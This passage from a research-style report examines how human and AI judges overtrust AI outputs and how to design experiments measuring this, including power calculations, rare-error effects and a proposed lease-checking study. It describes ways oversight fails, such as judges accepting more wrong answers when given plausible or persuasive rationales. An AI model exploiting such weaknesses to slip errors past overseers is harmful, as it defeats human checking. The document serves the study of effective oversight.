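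The evidence best supports showing sources first and holding back the verdict and the reasons for it. In two fact-checking experiments, people overrelied on the AI less when they saw sources than when they saw its reasoning. In the meal experiment, they overrelied less when they had to engage before following a suggestion. The team could also defend disregarding which design its users prefer, because people preferred the less effective option in the experiments on forced engagement, questions about plans, and the layout of reasoning.

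Much of the rest of the screen's design is guesswork. Nobody has tested whether a notice about missing evidence makes people search further, or whether a second checker corrects more errors than the AI's reason introduces. The experiments also don't show whether that reason should be one sentence or five. Fading the highlights on doubtful phrases is also untested on people. Even the well-supported choices rest partly on experiments with GPT-3.5, whose mistakes were more frequent and more obvious than those of current models, so the team would need to measure the effect with its own system and staff.

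### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Article 14 does not set a maximum for accepted errors or prescribe a format for explanations.

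The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about people's credit, so it would probably cover a European employer or bank using tools like those in the hiring and lending experiments. It probably would not cover the magazine's screen or the paralegal's lease checker.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament adopted amendments that June. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the eight categories of use listed in Annex III of the Act and leaves their human-oversight duties unchanged. The other high-risk deadline, for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act is expected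 to take full effect. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time.

The experiments give little reason to expect that a provider can meet the duty on automation bias with a general warning. Skitka's students and Google DeepMind's judges had such warnings and still accepted many errors. Warnings about the particular case, like the one in the apartment-pricing experiment, have worked better.

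## How should experiments with human judges test for overtrust?

Judges can score high on accuracy while overtrusting the AI, especially when its errors are rare. If an AI gets 95 per cent of its answers right, a judge who accepts every answer unread scores 95 per cent without catching any errors.

A milder case is easier to mistake for success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

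| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges working alone | 855 of 950 | 15 of 50 | 89% |
| Judges using a new oversight method | 922 of 950 | 30 of 50 | 94% |
| Accepting everything | 950 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 95% |

The new method raises the judges' accuracy by five points, but they also accept twice as many wrong outputs. Nobody would notice that increase unless the experimenters reported accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs.

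Pay can make overreliance worse, because a judge who earns a fixed sum for each correct verdict makes the most money per hour by accepting everything. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that the usual experiments reward overreliance in this way, and it reports reducing the problem by changing the incentives. One of the schemes it tested backfired because people pursued the reward at the expense of their decisions.

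In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images. Adding a plain explanation raised the models' average false acceptance rate from 57.6 to 70.3 per cent. Because the models also accepted more right answers, their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hid most of the increase in false acceptances.

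The design would suit human judges too. It kept each answer the same while varying the explanation, and it included two controls: a generic text with no specific content, and an explanation borrowed from another question. The generic text made the models slightly stricter and the borrowed explanation much stricter, so the models were responding to apparent support for the answer, not just to extra text.

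### People alone and the AI alone

An experiment also needs to measure how well people and the AI each do alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after talking to GPT-3.5, but the AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time.

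Xu and colleagues found a similar result when GPT-5-mini suggested two answers. On the questions where the model was least confident, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, but the model alone scored 37.7 per cent.

Beating both baselines doesn't prove that judges can spot a bad answer. In an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman's group, people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that part of the gain might have come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the AI on the rest. That strategy stops working once the AI knows everything the judge knows.

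Recchia's experiment shows why the judge should see a fixed output. Before the experiment, the researchers recorded the AI's answer to each question, and exactly one in four was wrong. Judges overcame a wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases, which implies a false acceptance rate of about 62 per cent. But in 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the judge may not have caught an error.

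### Short and long versions of the same claims

The simplest way to test brevity by itself is to pad a rationale. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) lengthened reviews of scientific papers without adding anything useful, then randomly assigned people to rate the short or long versions. The long versions averaged 4.29 and the short ones 3.73. This is better evidence that length alone can impress readers than Steyvers' experiment is, although the raters were scoring quality and had no wrong answers to catch.

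Asking a language model to shorten a rationale is riskier, because the model may also fix typos or change the tone. Judges would then compare a rough long text with a polished short one. *RATE* (2024) describes a remedy, developed for testing reward models, in which the model rewrites the text twice. For rationales, the model would shorten the original and then expand the short version, and judges would see only the two rewrites. *RATE* applied this correction to reward models and found that the preference for length others had measured in them may be mostly an artefact.

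### Natural errors, planted errors and good arguments for wrong answers

Planted errors are convenient because the experimenter knows where they are, but they may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on a system that answers questions from a database. Some checks stopped every planted error of the kind they targeted, and the others stopped 70 to 90 per cent. Together, the checks stopped only 43.7 per cent of the wrong answers the system produced by itself.

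*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that people had more trouble finding bugs that contractors had inserted into code than finding natural ones. But the natural bugs came from code in which a rater had already noticed a problem, so the set left out every bug the rater had missed. Experimenters who want natural errors should find them by comparing outputs with known answers rather than by collecting human complaints.

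Experimenters should also pair some wrong answers with the most persuasive argument a model can write for them, because ordinary rationales for wrong answers sometimes make the error easy to spot. Cai and colleagues tried this on 70 easy questions that the AI judges could answer correctly about 93 per cent of the time. The judges rejected 84 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw no argument and 77 per cent when they saw a persuasive one. Results for these cases should be reported separately, because a model instructed to answer correctly will produce fewer of them.

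### How many judges are enough?

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a rise in false acceptance from 28 per cent, about the rate for plain text in Nguyen's experiment, to 38 per cent. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

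= 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.2356) / 0.01 ≈ 343 independent judgements of wrong outputs.

Ten judgements by one person are not independent, because some people are more trusting than others. If each judge sees m wrong outputs and the correlation between one judge's verdicts is ρ, the experimenter has to multiply the total by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

That makes about 652 judgements, or 66 judges per group. The assumed correlation of 0.1 is reasonable. If the spreads between Nguyen's students are standard deviations, they imply correlations of about 0.05 for plain text and 0.2 for highlighted text.

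| Wrong outputs per judge | Judges needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 343 |
| 5 | 97 |
| 10 | 66 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 50 | 41 |

Showing each judge more errors has diminishing returns, and no number of errors would reduce the number of judges needed below about 35. Smaller effects require far more judges. Detecting a rise from 28 to 33 per cent, which is close to the smaller of Kim's two estimates, would take about 252 judges per group, each shown ten errors.

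Few studies are this large. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 finding that user studies at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, had a median of 20 participants. Palod's experiment had 25 people per format, who each judged four wrong answers, so it could reliably detect only differences of just over 20 points or more. Its failure to find smaller differences is very weak evidence that none exist.

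Small studies can also overestimate effects. If the true effect of highlights were 10 points, an experiment of Nguyen's size would have only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The observed rise would have to be at least 12 points to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate would be too high. Nguyen's estimate of 17 points may therefore overstate the effect.

Xu and colleagues rightly calculated their study's statistical power. The power to detect the 0.4-point gain from combining people with AI was 5.4 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect.

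### When errors are rare

These calculations count only wrong outputs. If an AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a judge has to check 200 outputs to see ten errors, which would take more than three hours at a minute each. Most experimenters save time by making about half the outputs wrong, but this may change how people judge them.

Psychologists have studied the problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Jeremy Wolfe's group found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent of the images did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

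*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to say that nothing was there, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

An overseer checking for rare wrong outputs is like someone searching pictures for a rare target, and accepting a wrong output is like missing the target. With plain text, Nguyen's students had a d′ (ability to tell right from wrong outputs) of 1.39 and a c (bias, where negative values mean a lean towards accepting) of −0.11. If making errors rarer lowered c to −0.61 without changing d′, the share of wrong outputs they accepted would rise from 28 to 47 per cent. The size of that shift is a guess, and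 rarity may affect people differently when they check an argument than when they search a picture.

The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they kept seeing how rare targets were. In some tasks without feedback, people show no shift, or even begin to see the rare category more often. Judges in an experiment should therefore get the same feedback as the overseers they represent, which is often none.

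Using more judges may not reduce the number of missed errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average, and a majority vote of seven missed even more, because voting helps only if most voters are right. The students had no feedback during the main task but knew the proportion of cancerous cells, so people may miss errors simply because they expect few.

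In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers into the ordinary work and gave workers feedback on them. Cancerous cells appeared in 20 per cent of the ordinary images. Workers missed fewer of these cancerous images when half the feedback images were cancerous than when only 20 per cent were. A company could similarly mix known errors into an overseer's queue, though it should expect more false alarms.

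### The same judges over many sessions

Most experiments last less than an hour, but an overseer may use the same display for years. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested whether a long series of tasks is enough to cause overreliance. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation with the help of a simple classifier. About half the participants read all 50 in one session, and the others did ten sessions of five biographies, at least an hour apart. Only some participants saw highlights in the text. Every block of five contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance from block to block.

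| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| One session, with or without highlights | 47% | 60% |
| Ten sessions, no highlights | 56% | 51% |
| Ten sessions, highlights | 58% | 71% |

These false acceptance rates come from the study's regression line. People also spent less time on each biography as they went on. The pattern suggests that highlights become more harmful with use, at least when people work in short sessions. But each group had only about 12 people, and averaged over all 50 biographies, neither highlights nor the number of sessions made a significant difference.

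Zhang and colleagues kept the sessions short to make them less tiring, but participants were annoyed by how many there were. Overreliance may have risen because participants were bored or because they had come to trust the classifier, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question.

Separating such effects requires some judges to start using the AI later than others. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They propose giving some people the AI throughout, never giving it to others, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered dates.

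Suppose judges accept 30 per cent of errors without highlights, 35 per cent on their first day with them and 50 per cent after a month. The immediate effect is 5 points, and the effect of getting used to highlights is another 15. If judges who lose the highlights after a month accept 38 per cent, they have also become 8 points worse at working alone. Switching highlights on and off at random for the same judge would make these effects hard to separate, because habits carry over from one case to the next.

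### Can language models replace the judges?

Simulating judges with a language model is less expensive than recruiting hundreds of people, but it may be unreliable for testing whether short rationales do more harm when they leave out a key step. That would be an interaction, where one factor changes the effect of another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a large replication effort in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions. The model often produced larger effects than people did, and sometimes showed effects where people had shown none.

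*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compares how often people and language models rely on an AI's answers. In the original human study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to use the answer or look it up. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90 per cent of the time. Of four small models given the same choice, three relied on it 0, 5 and 10 per cent of the time, and the fourth did so 95 per cent of the time.

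The best of the larger models was still off by an average of 22.5 points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points, while a second human sample would be expected to be off by about 3.5. Assuming that the subject made no difference was more accurate than using the simulation, with an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and stronger models might do better.

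A language model can be a poor substitute for human judges even if it judges better than they do. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided the same legal case as a group of court judges and followed precedent more faithfully than they did. Its decisions resembled those of students. Whether or not that is good judging, it doesn't predict what the court judges would do.

Simulated users of AI agents differ from people in similar ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models with 451 people on the same tasks. The models were more cooperative and more like one another than the people were, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated an agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on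 moderately difficult ones.

Using many models doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the same design-effect formula, ten such judges provide as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones.

Newer models may not share the human tendency to overtrust explanations. Of the fourteen AI judges that Cai and colleagues tested, twelve rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more. An experimenter who used either of those two to simulate people would have concluded that explanations are safe.

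Models can still help to prepare an experiment, for example by checking that two rationales make the same claims. They may also help researchers learn more from a small human sample. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes designs that combine human and simulated answers, giving the simulated ones some weight if they help predict how people respond. Researchers still need human judges to determine how much weight to give them.

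### An experiment on short explanations

The paralegal's lease suggests a suitable task. Judges with some legal training would answer yes-or-no questions about leases, with the whole lease always available, and a panel of property lawyers would settle the right answers beforehand. The experimenters would randomly assign 882 judges to these displays:

| What judges see besides the lease | Judges |
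|---|---|
| Nothing | 126 |
| The AI's verdict | 252 |
| Verdict and short rationale, key step included | 126 |
| Verdict and short rationale, key step left out | 126 |
| Verdict and long rationale, key step included | 126 |
| Verdict and long rationale, key step left out | 126 |

Each pair of rationales would make the same claims, in about 40 words in the short version and about 160 in the long one. Separately, the experimenters would cut the key step from rationales for wrong answers. In the paralegal's tenant example, that step is the false statement that nothing else in the lease limits clause 14, which gives a judge something to check. The experimenters would also cut a comparable step from rationales for right answers, so that judges could not identify wrong answers by the missing step.

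Each judge would check 20 outputs in each of five weekly sessions, without feedback. In every group, half the judges would see outputs that were wrong 50 per cent of the time, and the other half would see outputs that were wrong 10 per cent of the time, so everyone would see at least ten errors. Half the errors would be the AI's own, and half would be wrong answers that a model had been assigned to defend as well as it could. Each wrong answer would appear with every display, to different judges, so that no display had easier errors than another.

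Judges would see the AI's output from the start, as most overseers do. Only four of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed showed the advice from the start. Another 20 used a multi-step procedure, in which people typically answer before they see the advice.

The main measure would be the false acceptance rate. The experimenters would also report the correct acceptance rate, sensitivity (d′), response bias (c), the time spent, whether judges opened the decisive page of the lease, and how all of these changed between the first session and the last. Comparing the 252 judges who saw short rationales with the 252 who saw long ones would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. If there were no difference, the experiment would have about the same chance of ruling out a 5-point rise. It could reliably detect an interaction between length and the missing step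 only if the interaction were at least about 10 points.

| Result for wrong outputs | Answer to the title question |
|---|---|
| Judges accept more with short rationales than with long ones or the verdict alone | Yes, brevity itself causes overtrust |
| Judges accept more when the key step is missing, at either length | Only when the short version leaves out what would expose the error |
| Judges accept more with any rationale than with the verdict alone, whatever its length | Explanations cause overtrust, but short ones are no worse |
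| Short rationales add less than 5 points to either comparison, with the whole confidence interval below 5 | No, or too little to matter for most uses |

The second and third results could occur together. An effect found only among judges who saw 50 per cent errors would be weak evidence about overseers whose AI is usually right.
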